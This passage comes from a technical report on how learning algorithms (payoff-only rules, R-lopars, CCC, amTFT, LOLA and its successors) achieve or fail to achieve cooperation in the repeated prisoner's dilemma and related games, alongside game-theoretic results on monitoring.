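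A cleverer player can do much better. Shah and Marden describe one that never experiments while content but sometimes becomes discontent when nothing has changed, much more often if its payoff is below the maximum. In their prisoner's dilemma, which has slightly different payoffs, such a player with ε = 0.01 would on average abandon mutual cooperation after about three rounds but keep exploiting its rival for about 840. As ε shrinks, the pair spends nearly all its time with the follower cooperating and the other player defecting.

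No other payoff-only rule with the same guarantee can avoid this weakness. The proof uses a player that follows the shared rule but feeds it altered payoffs. Suppose it replaces 5/6 with 0.90, 1/2 with 0.02 and 1/6 with 0.01, and leaves 0 unchanged:

| Outcome | Altered payoff | Rival's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Only the altering player defects | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
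| Only the rival defects | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both defect | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Nobody else sees this player's payoffs, so play proceeds exactly as it would if the altered payoffs were real. Because the guarantee requires the shared rule to find the highest total in that altered game, which is 0.90, the rule leads the rival to cooperate while the altering player defects. That player's real payoff is then 5 instead of 3, and the rival cannot detect the exploitation.

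Shah and Marden also proved that every payoff-only rule fails in some game where one player always takes the same action. In their three-player example, once the third player stops changing its action, the first player's payoff no longer depends on what the second does. The first player then cannot tell that its own choice is depriving the second of a large payoff. They suggest that a robust rule may need communication or some form of coordination.

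### Rules that aim for a Nash equilibrium

Players have a reason to abandon an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, so many researchers have asked whether learners can reach an equilibrium without seeing one another's payoffs. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) reviews their answers. A learning rule is "uncoupled" if a player uses its own payoff table and everyone's past actions, but not the others' payoffs. It is "completely uncoupled" if the player uses only the payoffs it has received.

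Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that a broad class of uncoupled rules cannot converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even though the players see each other's actions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2006 that players who see only their own payoffs can still achieve a weaker result, in which they spend most of their time close to an equilibrium but may leave it. In their method, regret testing, a player keeps the same policy for a long stretch and occasionally tries other actions. If one of these gives a clearly higher average payoff, the player picks a new policy at random.

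Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, describe a more selective learning rule. If a game is interdependent and has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who follow the rule spend most of their time in whichever such equilibrium has the highest total payoff. For example, if two players earn 40 each in one equilibrium and 50 each in another, they end up mostly in the second.

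Their rule also uses benchmarks and moods, but differs from that of Marden and colleagues in two ways. First, a content player adopts an experimental action only if it yields a higher payoff than the benchmark, and then with a probability that rises with the gain. Second, a player whose payoff changes when it hasn't experimented waits another round before responding. One drop makes it "watchful" and a second makes it discontent, while one rise makes it "hopeful" and a second raises its benchmark payoff.

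In the prisoner's dilemma, these changes favour defection. When both players are cooperating, one experiment can be enough to end cooperation, because the experimenter's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and it may go on defecting. When both are defecting, an experimenter's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so it goes back to defecting. Its rival receives 5 for one round and becomes hopeful, but its payoff then returns to the benchmark and it keeps defecting. Disturbing mutual defection takes two experiments in quick succession, so both players defect most of the time.

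This rule can be faster, though, because its players experiment with probability ε instead of ε^*c*, so experiments don't become rarer as the group grows. In the resource-sharing game, Gaveau and colleagues found that the waiting time grew no faster than a fixed power of the number of players. With few players, the two rules took about equally long, but Pradelski and Young's kept the players at the best outcome more of the time.

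The same rule can lead to cooperation if each "action" is a policy for a whole match. Suppose two players choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection before every match of 200 rounds. If both use tit-for-tat, they average 3 points a round, while a player who switches to constant defection averages 1.02. Mutual tit-for-tat is now an equilibrium with a higher total payoff than mutual defection, so the rule selects it. However, each trial takes 200 rounds instead of one, and tit-for-tat again requires players to find out what their rival did in the previous round.

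## Can past rewards stand in for the rival's actions?

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can work out its rival's last action from its own payoff, and Crandall and colleagues built a Q-learner called R-lopars that uses this. R-lopars keeps separate estimates for each combination of its own last action and last payoff, rather than for each combination of the two players' last actions. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four such combinations, one for each outcome of the previous round, so R-lopars can learn the same policies as a learner that sees its rival's actions, including tit-for-tat. It doesn't need the payoff table because it learns directly what to do after, for example, receiving 0 for cooperating, without translating that payoff into an action by the rival.

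The algorithm works like this:

1. For the first 50 to 100 rounds, it acts at random and notes the highest payoff it receives.
2. It sets all its estimates to the value of receiving that payoff forever. With a highest payoff of 5 and a discount factor of 0.95, this is 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100.
3. From then on, it usually takes the action with the higher estimate, and it updates one estimate after each round with a learning rate of 0.1.
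4. It explores up to 10% of the time at first and less often later. It doesn't explore at all if it has recently been in the situation with the highest estimate in its table.

Two learners cannot both earn 5 a round, so these optimistic estimates have to fall. While the estimates for the next situation are still at 100, a round of mutual cooperation lowers the learner's estimate for its action by 0.2, mutual defection lowers it by 0.4, and cooperating alone lowers it by 0.5. The learner keeps switching away from actions whose estimates have fallen, and estimates fall more slowly under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In the long run, steady mutual cooperation is worth 60 and steady mutual defection 20. If mutual cooperation ends up with the highest estimate, the last step also stops the players from disrupting it by exploring. The high starting estimates work much like a high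 starting aspiration in a satisficing rule.

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues relies on similarly optimistic starting estimates, though for payoffs that favour cooperation much more. Designers can't directly set a neural network's starting estimates, so Bertrand and colleagues first had a network play a random rival for 500 iterations, which left it defecting. It then played itself and had learned win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

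R-lopars's optimistic estimates fall slowly. If two R-lopars players kept defecting, their estimates for defecting would take 139 rounds to fall from 100 to 60, and each player has eight estimates in its table. This slow decline and the random opening would make R-lopars a poor choice for a match of 200 rounds.

### A modest score and a complete takeover

Crandall and colleagues compared R-lopars with ten other algorithms that see only their own payoffs, including two satisficing rules and several other Q-learners. They used twelve well-known two-player games and 600 randomly generated ones. Every algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself for 300,000 rounds. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, R-lopars had the highest average across the twelve well-known games, 0.633, followed by one of the satisficing rules with 0.598. It also came first in all three groups of random games,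 whether the players' interests coincided, partly conflicted or were directly opposed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 0.60 and mutual defection 0.20, one-fifth of this report's payoffs. The three best algorithms were a satisficing rule, which averaged 0.361, R-lopars, at 0.360, and the other satisficing rule, at 0.358. These averages equal about 1.8 points on this report's scale, closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to that for mutual cooperation. The 11 algorithms also competed in an evolving population, where they started with equal shares and those with higher payoffs spread. After 1,000 generations of the prisoner's dilemma, R-lopars made up the entire population.

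Both results are possible because the tournament gave every partner equal weight, while evolution changes the mix of partners. Suppose an algorithm earns 3 points a round with three of the eleven entrants, including its own copy, and 1.35 with the other eight. It averages 1.80 in the tournament. If those three entrants grow to half the population, its average rises to 2.18, and at 90% it reaches 2.84. A learner that defects against its own copies earns only about 1 point from them, so it can't benefit in the same way from becoming more common.

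The satisficing rules also did very well with their own copies, so they should have benefited too. R-lopars probably displaced them because it did better against other kinds of learner, as Crandall and colleagues found when they averaged over all twelve games. A slight advantage is enough when it compounds. If one algorithm always earns 1% more than another, the ratio of their shares grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations.

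R-lopars was less successful in Chicken and in Stag Hunt, a game in which players fail to cooperate only because they fear the other player will defect. The two satisficing rules took over the population in both games, and R-lopars was not among the three best algorithms in the tournament.

The last payoff matters because it lets a learner tell mutual cooperation from being exploited. Another entrant, a Q-learner with the same high starting estimates as R-lopars, remembered only its own last action and so could not tell the two apart. It came third overall in the named games but died out in the evolving populations because its copies did worse with one another. High starting estimates also helped, since the same learner averaged 0.597 with them and 0.583 with random ones.

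R-lopars treats each distinct payoff as a separate situation, which works only if the game has few possible payoffs. If random variation turned a payoff of 3 into 3.01 or 2.98, each new value would add a situation with two untested estimates, and the learner would rarely meet the same situation twice. In such a game, a player can instead use its total payoff over many rounds, where random variation tends to average out.

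### Keeping a running total

Peysakhovich and Lerer took this approach in consequentialist conditional cooperation, or CCC. A CCC player starts with two trained policies, one cooperative and one selfish, and uses its average payoff so far to choose between them. It cooperates while the average is above a threshold and is selfish otherwise. The threshold is

*T* = (1 − α) × ρ_CC + α × ρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the player's average payoff when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average payoff when it cooperates with a selfish rival. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher α makes the player more lenient. With the payoffs used here, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so if α is 0.1, the player cooperates as long as it has averaged more than 2.7 points.

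The table shows two CCC players who have cooperated for four rounds when one of them defects by accident:

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | Averages so far | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 3.40, 2.40 | The first cooperates, the second defects |
| 6 | Only the second defects | 0, 5 | 2.83, 2.83 | Both cooperate |
| 7 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.86, 2.86 | Both cooperate from now on |

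Two copies of tit-for-tat would have kept alternating between 5 and 0. Here, the first player makes up for its mistake by cooperating in round 6, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". After ten or more rounds of cooperation, a single defection would not push the other player's average below 2.7. But if the accident happens in the first or second round, both averages soon fall below 2.7, and both players then defect permanently.

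Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if the rival follows its cooperative policy, both players' long-run average payoffs match those of mutual cooperation. They also proved that if the rival keeps the player's average below *T*, the rival earns no more in the long run than it would if both were selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative rival averages 3 points a round, while one that keeps the player below *T* averages at most 1.

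The first guarantee holds because a cooperative rival gives the player at least ρ_CC a round on average, whichever policy the player uses. The player's total therefore keeps rising further above the threshold. Eventually, the surplus is so large that bad luck is very unlikely to use it up, and the player cooperates from then on. For the second guarantee, a player whose average stays below *T* always follows its selfish policy. The two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the rival can't do better than to be selfish too.

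The theorem assumes that long-run average payoffs don't depend on how the game starts, a property called ergodicity. A lake where overfishing can wipe out the fish for good doesn't have this property. An early mistake would lower the player's payoffs forever, however well the rival behaved afterwards.

The method also assumes that a player who mixes selfish play with cooperation does at least as well against a cooperator as one who always cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a case where this fails. If cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, a player who keeps changing policy may get stuck in the middle and earn nothing. They suggest setting a lower threshold for turning selfish than for returning to cooperation, so that the player follows each policy for longer.

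A calculating rival can still exploit the player despite these guarantees. If the rival defects in slightly fewer than one round in ten, it can keep the player's average just above 2.7, so the player goes on cooperating. The rival then averages almost 3.2 points. A smaller α would reduce this gain, but it would also make the player more likely to mistake bad luck for defection.

In a real match, the threshold has to allow for luck and for small differences between the players' cooperative policies. A CCC player therefore runs simulated games alongside the real one. Both players cooperate in 32 of them, and only the CCC player cooperates in another 32. For the Fishery game, Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold for the player's total at each point in the game by adding 95% of the 10th-percentile total from the cooperative simulations to 5% of the average total from the others.

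In Fishery, neither player can see the other catch young fish. Over 1,000 time steps, the CCC players cooperated with cooperators and with one another, and they quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting. The CCC players had never trained with these partners and never saw them act, so their success is good evidence that past rewards can stand in for a rival's actions.

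### Judging an action before its results arrive

If a player can see its rival's actions, it doesn't have to wait for the results. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, for this case. It also has a cooperative and a selfish policy, but it switches between them differently:

1. It compares the rival's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have taken.
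2. If they differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each of the two actions if both players cooperated from then on. The difference in the rival's average payoff is the rival's estimated gain.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a limit, it follows the selfish policy long enough to cost the rival more than it gained. It then clears the total and returns to cooperation.

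In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation, so two rounds of retaliation are enough to outweigh the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem implies that amTFT can deter defection here if the discount factor is above 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after its punishment whatever the rival did in the meantime. A permanent defector can therefore exploit amTFT repeatedly in a very long match, unless each punishment is longer than the last.

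Because amTFT responds to gains, it ignores harmless differences in style. In Coins, two amTFT players averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two players using the rule that punished any departure from its own cooperative policy. Against a defector, an amTFT player scored 16 points less than a second defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less.

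Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners in Coins against fixed partners. Those paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it, while those paired with amTFT learned to cooperate. Both players then earned more than two selfish learners did when playing each other. The researchers could not repeat this in Pong because their training method was unstable with the settings required.

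Pong allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a player gains 1 point by scoring and the other loses 2, so both do best by gently hitting the ball back and forth. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's risky version, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points instead of a certain loss of 2. The table shows the results of the three tests from the first section in games of 1,000 time steps. Each cell gives the ordinary version's score, then the risky version's.

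| Policy | Self-play | Safety | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0, −0.7 | −18.4, −23.6 | −12.3, −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9, −5.8 | 0, 0 | −18.4, −22.6 |
| CCC | 0, −0.2 | −4.6, −12.2 | 3.3, −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6, −3.6 | −5.2, −3.1 | 2.6, 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three tests, and it needs far less computation during play. In the risky version, CCC no longer protected its user well, and its rival earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. If a defector scores ten times in a game, there is a 35% chance that the CCC player loses nothing, so it can't detect the defection from its total. A longer game would solve this problem. amTFT estimates the average loss an action causes, so it deterred defection about as well as before. In both versions, however, two amTFT players did worse together than two CCC players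 did, probably because errors in the estimates sometimes led them to punish harmless play.

People seem to rely on results more than they should. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose which of two dice to roll to split a sum of money. One die usually gave an equal split and the other an unequal one. Their partners' responses depended heavily on how the die landed, though only the choice of die showed what the person had intended. A CCC player would respond only to the result, and an amTFT player only to the choice of die.

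### What the player must have before the match

During a match, a CCC player needs only its own payoffs and its own view of the game. Before the match, though, the designer has to train a selfish policy by rewarding each of two agents for its own payoff, and a cooperative policy by rewarding both for the sum of their payoffs. Training the cooperative policy therefore requires the rival's payoffs as well. Training took 40,000 games in Fishery and 100,000 in Coins. The player also has to be able to simulate the game from both sides to calculate its threshold. R-lopars needs none of this, but it has to learn during the match, and Crandall and colleagues tested it only in games with a fixed payoff table.

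CCC does not need to know how long the match will last, since it can calculate the threshold for each round as it comes. But its guarantees apply to the very long run, and it has no defence against a rival that knows which round is last and defects just before the end.

CCC and amTFT also assume that both players mean the same thing by cooperation. Suppose a lone defector received 7 points instead of 5. The highest possible total would then be 7, and the fairest way to reach it would be to take turns defecting, which gives each player an average of 3.5 points a round. But if both players plan to defect in odd rounds, they each receive 1 and 3 in turn and average only 2. Two well-meaning players could then mistake each other for defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich exclude such games by assuming that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other. They define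 cooperation as maximising the sum of payoffs, which is natural in symmetric games, but note that people also care about equality and social norms. A designer can choose a different goal for the cooperative policy, as long as the rival's designer chooses the same one.

### What game theory allows

Game theorists have long studied cooperation between players who cannot see each other's actions. They call what players learn about past play "monitoring," and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out three main kinds. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees what everyone did. Under public monitoring, all players see the same imperfect signal, and under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal. A player that sees only its own noisy payoffs has private monitoring, the hardest of the three cases.

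A cartel is the classic example of public monitoring. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed firms that agree to restrict their output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand was weak. The firms can still sustain the cartel by starting a temporary price war whenever the price falls too far. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars break out when demand is weak.

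Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a bad public signal follows 5% of the rounds in which both players cooperate and half of those in which one defects. After each bad signal, both players defect for three rounds. Patient players who cooperate in all other rounds average 2.74 points per round, while a player who defects in those rounds too averages 2.6. With only two rounds of punishment, defecting would earn slightly more points than cooperating. Three rounds of punishment can therefore sustain cooperation, but the players lose about a quarter of a point per round to punishments that follow rounds in which both cooperated.

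With private signals, the players can't agree on when to start a punishment, and a player that retaliates may look like an unprovoked defector. A player that is sure its rival always cooperates will also blame a bad signal on chance and see no reason to punish. But if it never punishes, the rival has no reason to cooperate.

Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way around this for patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals. A folk theorem is a result showing that players can sustain any possible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could secure alone. In Ely and Välimäki's equilibria, each player randomises so that its rival does equally well by cooperating or defecting. The rival then doesn't have to guess what the player has seen. With the payoffs used here, accurate signals and a 90% chance of another round,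 the following policy has this effect:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| Only the rival defected | 89% |
| Only the player defected | 6% |
| Both defected | 0% |

When the player is cooperating, a rival that defects gains 2 points at once but creates an 11% chance that the player will defect in the next round. That would reduce the rival's long-run total by 18 points, so the expected loss is also 2 points. If the player starts by cooperating, the rival can therefore expect 30 points over the whole match whatever it does. When signals are slightly inaccurate, slightly different probabilities restore the balance.

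The same balance makes these equilibria fragile, because a rival that earns the same payoff whatever it does has no reason to keep playing its equilibrium strategy. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, showed that such equilibria do not survive small changes in how potential opponents behave, and that essentially none is evolutionarily stable.

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that a folk theorem holds without communication for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, if each player can receive enough different signals. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, gave conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure of both the payoffs and how the public signals depend on actions. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation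 in repeated games*, extended this work to players who must learn about the game from noisy private signals.

Patience can make up for poor signals only to a limited extent. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived an upper limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on their patience, the precision of their signals and how much their payoffs vary. This fits the results from risky Pong, where CCC failed when individual payoffs carried little information and the game was too short for enough of it to accumulate.

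Hidden actions are a more serious problem when players don't know how long play is likely to last. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* examines policies that must remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. A player who knows only that the match is likely to be long would need such a policy. Under perfect monitoring, a folk theorem still holds. But if signals are private, and one player's errors are independent of the other's, the only equilibrium of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. In the policy in the table above, for example, the two middle probabilities would have to be about 95% and 3% if the chance of another round were 95% instead of 90%, so a player who doesn't know the true chance can't choose them correctly.

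These theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that learners will find them. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learners and gradient learners with limited memory can, with high probability, settle on almost any outcome the folk theorem allows. The learners must see each other's actions, be patient and start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. The researchers conclude that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" such outcomes, but their theorem doesn't show how close the learners have to start. It also applies to mutual defection, so learners that start near that equilibrium are likely to stay there.

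Their proof requires strict equilibria, in which a player does worse by changing its policy. It therefore extends to some cases of public monitoring, including certain equilibria with permanent punishment, but it does not cover Ely and Välimäki's equilibria, which are designed to make players indifferent. Other equilibria under private monitoring generally require each player to use the whole history of play to keep revising its beliefs about what the other has seen and believes. Learners that remember only a fixed number of rounds usually cannot represent such policies.

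## What does a model of the rival and its learning add?

A player that can see its rival's actions can build an opponent model, an estimate of the rival's policy. The simplest models forecast the rival's next move from how often it has cooperated so far. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this forecast doesn't change the best move, because defecting scores more against either move. If a player puts the chance of cooperation at 90%, it can expect 4.6 points from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. At 10%, it can expect 1.4 and 0.3.

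A model of the rival is more useful if it predicts how the rival will respond to the player's actions. For example, a player that knows it faces tit-for-tat in a long match does best to cooperate. But a learning rival may soon abandon the policy the player has just estimated, so some algorithms try to estimate something that changes more slowly, such as the rival's goodwill or how it learns.

### Estimating goodwill

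Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, give each player an attitude, a number *A* between −1 and 1. The player values an outcome at its own payoff plus *A* times the rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*A* and defecting is worth 5, so the player prefers to cooperate if *A* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*A* and defecting is worth 1 + *A*, so it prefers to cooperate if *A* is above 1/4.

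The player has to infer its rival's attitude from the rival's actions. It keeps 400 guesses, each of which combines an attitude with an assumption about what the rival believes and which equilibrium the rival plays. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. It then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the rival's, within the range 0 to 1. Two players who do this gradually raise each other's attitudes until they cooperate fully. Against a selfish rival, the player's attitude is only about 0.1, so the rival has little to exploit.

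Damer and Gini tested this on sequences of 100 randomly generated games, each with 16 actions per player and each played only once. Tit-for-tat would be useless in this setting because the actions change their meaning from game to game. The player kept earning high payoffs even when its rival's attitude drifted considerably, but it could learn nothing useful if the rival picked an entirely new attitude more often than about once every 20 games. These rivals changed at random, and a rival that feigned goodwill might do more damage.

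The player must see the rival's actions and know both payoff tables, but it ignores how many games remain. It would probably learn more slowly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a choice between two actions shows only which side of a threshold the rival's attitude lies on, while a choice among 16 rules out many possible attitudes.

### Testing what the rival is learning

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, consider people who each deploy a learning algorithm to act for them. Their own algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, punishes a rival for learning the wrong thing:

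1. During play, it trains a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs and a punishing policy that minimises the rival's payoff.
2. It fits two models to the rival's actions. One assumes that the rival is also learning to maximise the sum, with an unknown amount of exploration. The other can represent any policy.
3. After each episode of 20 rounds, it compares how well the models explain the rival's recent actions. If the unrestricted model is clearly better, it punishes for one episode and announces this, so that the rival does not mistake the punishment for defection.

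Suppose a cooperative learner would cooperate in 95% of rounds at this stage, but the rival has cooperated in only 16 of the last 20. An unrestricted model with a cooperation rate of 80% makes those actions about 16 times as likely as the cooperative model does, but a cooperative learner could still have defected that often by chance. The algorithm therefore resamples the recorded rounds many times and, at the setting used in the experiments, punishes only if the unrestricted model outperforms the cooperative one in at least 95% of the samples. At the same rate of defection, it would need roughly 55 rounds to reach that threshold.

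In both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, two copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built a rival that had access to the test, simulated it, and defected whenever it predicted that the defection would go undetected. This rival ended up cooperating too, probably because it came to predict punishment for any defection worth making.

The algorithm has to see the rival's actions and payoffs, and both designers must agree on what counts as cooperative learning. A well-meaning rival that learned differently might fail the test for cooperative learning. Even in Coins, where several equally short paths can lead to a coin, Clifton and Riché had to adjust the cooperative model so that a rival's harmless choice of path did not count as defection. Their theory measures payoffs as averages over an endless match, so it does not protect against defection in a known last episode.

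### Steering the rival's next update

Learning tit-for-tat reacts to what the rival has learned. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, an algorithm that tries to influence what the rival learns next. This is called opponent shaping, and LOLA was the first algorithm to do it explicitly.

Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA learner looks for the change in its own policy that would raise its payoff after the rival's next update. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the players' expected payoffs. LOLA assumes that the rival is a naive learner with learning rate η, so the rival's next update is

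Δθ₂ = η × (slope of *V*₂ in θ₂).

If the update is small, the player's payoff afterwards is roughly

*V*₁ + Δθ₂ × (slope of *V*₁ in θ₂).

The player can influence Δθ₂, because its own policy affects which changes pay off for the rival. LOLA therefore moves θ₁ in the direction

(slope of *V*₁ in θ₁) + η × (slope of *V*₁ in θ₂) × (effect of θ₁ on the slope of *V*₂ in θ₂).

The first part is the update a naive learner would make. The second part multiplies what the player gains from a change in the rival's policy by the player's influence on that change.

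Anticipating the rival's learning does not produce cooperation on its own. Take two players without memory who cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. The naive part is −(1 + *q*), as before. The player gains 4 − *p* for each unit by which *q* rises, but the rival's slope is −(1 + *p*), which falls as *p* rises. The LOLA learner's direction is therefore

−(1 + *q*) − η(4 − *p*).

Both parts push towards defection. A rival gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so a player that cooperates more gives a memoryless rival a stronger reason to defect. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting gains 1 point in either case, so the extra part would be zero.

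### Why LOLA needs reciprocity

Now let the first player remember the rival's last action. It cooperates with probability *a* after the rival cooperated and with probability *b* after the rival defected. The rival still has no memory and cooperates with probability *q*, so the first player's overall rate of cooperation is *x* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*. Without discounting, the rival's average payoff is 1 + 4*x* − *q* − *xq*. Since *x* rises by *a* − *b* for each unit by which *q* rises, the slope of the rival's payoff is

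(*a* − *b*)(4 − *q*) − (1 + *x*).

The rival gains by cooperating more often if (*a* − *b*)(4 − *q*) exceeds 1 + *x*. If the first player ignores the rival's actions, *a* equals *b* and the condition never holds. Under tit-for-tat, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the left side exceeds the right by 3 − 2*q*, which is always positive. A player that always repays cooperation can forgive up to a third of defections and still keep the rival cooperating all the time.

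Raising *a* increases the rival's slope, and raising *b* lowers it. LOLA's extra part therefore pushes *a* up and *b* down, towards tit-for-tat, while the naive part pushes both down. Which part wins depends on the learning rate that the player attributes to its rival. If *a*, *b* and *q* all start at 1/2, the figures are:

| | Naive part | Extra part if η = 0.01 | Extra part if η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
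| Cooperation after cooperation (*a*) | −0.75 | +0.105 | +1.05 |
| Cooperation after defection (*b*) | −0.75 | −0.14 | −1.40 |

When η is 0.1, the player becomes more likely to cooperate after its rival cooperates and much less likely to cooperate after its rival defects. Both probabilities fall when η is 0.01, as they do for a naive learner.

Suppose η is 0.1 and each player moves by a tenth of its slope at every update. The LOLA learner stops forgiving defection within three updates, and the rival soon starts to cooperate more. Once the rival cooperates in most rounds, the naive part becomes stronger and the LOLA learner begins to defect. In the end, the rival cooperates 58% of the time and the LOLA learner only about 20%. The LOLA learner averages 3 points and the rival 1.1, barely more than under mutual defection. LOLA pushes its rival to cooperate, but cooperates itself only as far as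 necessary. If the rival always cooperated and never learned, the LOLA learner would stop cooperating altogether.

None of this works unless the player can make its actions depend on the rival's. It must see the rival's actions or, as R-lopars does, tell them apart by its own payoffs. The rival must also notice that its actions affect the player's, instead of treating the player's current rate of cooperation as fixed.

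### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested memory-one learners with a discount factor of 0.96. If we add 3 to all their payoffs, which leaves the incentives unchanged, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. On this scale, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 points a round over 50 runs, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged 1.94. The LOLA learners usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled matches, their average fell only to 1.83.

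The researchers also let different learners play each other. Second-order LOLA, in the last column, assumes that its rival is an ordinary LOLA learner instead of a naive one. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Rival naive | Rival LOLA | Rival second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

A naive learner can expect to gain by switching to LOLA against any of these rivals. A naive learner also does better against a LOLA learner than against another naive learner, although the LOLA learner gets the larger share.

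All these players could read the parameters that determined the rival's policy. A real rival is unlikely to reveal them, so Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them. It chooses the parameters that make the rival's observed actions most likely and uses them in the same formula. In Coins, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they could read the rival's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them. If a share *s* of the coins is picked up by the player of the matching colour, the two players together earn 2*s* − 1 points per coin. Estimating the parameters therefore cut the joint gain from about 0.6 to about 0.2 points per coin, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

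### What if both players assume that the other is naive?

When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly predicts the other's update. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a game in which this leads to a bad outcome. Two cyclists on a tandem face in opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. The first cyclist's loss is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and the second's is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*, so each wants to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their forces do not roughly cancel.

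At the game's stable points, the forces *x* and *y* add up to 1 and the two losses average zero. A LOLA learner calculates that if it pedals harder, its partner will ease off. When both learners act on this, neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, their forces add up to 4/3 and their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

An older method called LookAhead avoids the problem. A LookAhead learner predicts the rival's next update and adapts to it, but does not try to influence it. In the memoryless prisoner's dilemma, this replaces *q* with its predicted value in −(1 + *q*), so the learner still defects. A newer algorithm, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), combines LookAhead with LOLA. It gives LOLA's shaping term full weight unless the term would pull too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and it reduces the weight near any point where naive learners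 would stop changing.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable point if it starts near one and takes small enough steps. In the tandem game, its losses averaged zero. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did, while LookAhead mostly defected. SOS still needs both players' payoffs and parameters and assumes a naive rival.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the false assumption was to blame. One way to correct it is to have each player assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on. These chains do not always converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the predicted updates roughly double at every level. COLA instead trains two neural networks, one for each player's update, until each update is the right response to the other.

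Correct assumptions did not remove the arrogance. COLA's players still missed the stable points of the tandem game, and Willi and colleagues proved that no linear pair of mutually correct updates can preserve more than one of them. COLA did make learning steadier when the assumed learning rate was high. At such rates in the prisoner's dilemma, it learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible joint payoff. However, the networks' predictions about each other remained noticeably wrong in that game, so it is not a clean test of the effect of correct assumptions.

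Foerster's team had already found something similar. A second-order LOLA learner models an ordinary LOLA rival correctly, but it earned 1.83 against that rival, less than the 1.96 that another ordinary LOLA learner earned.

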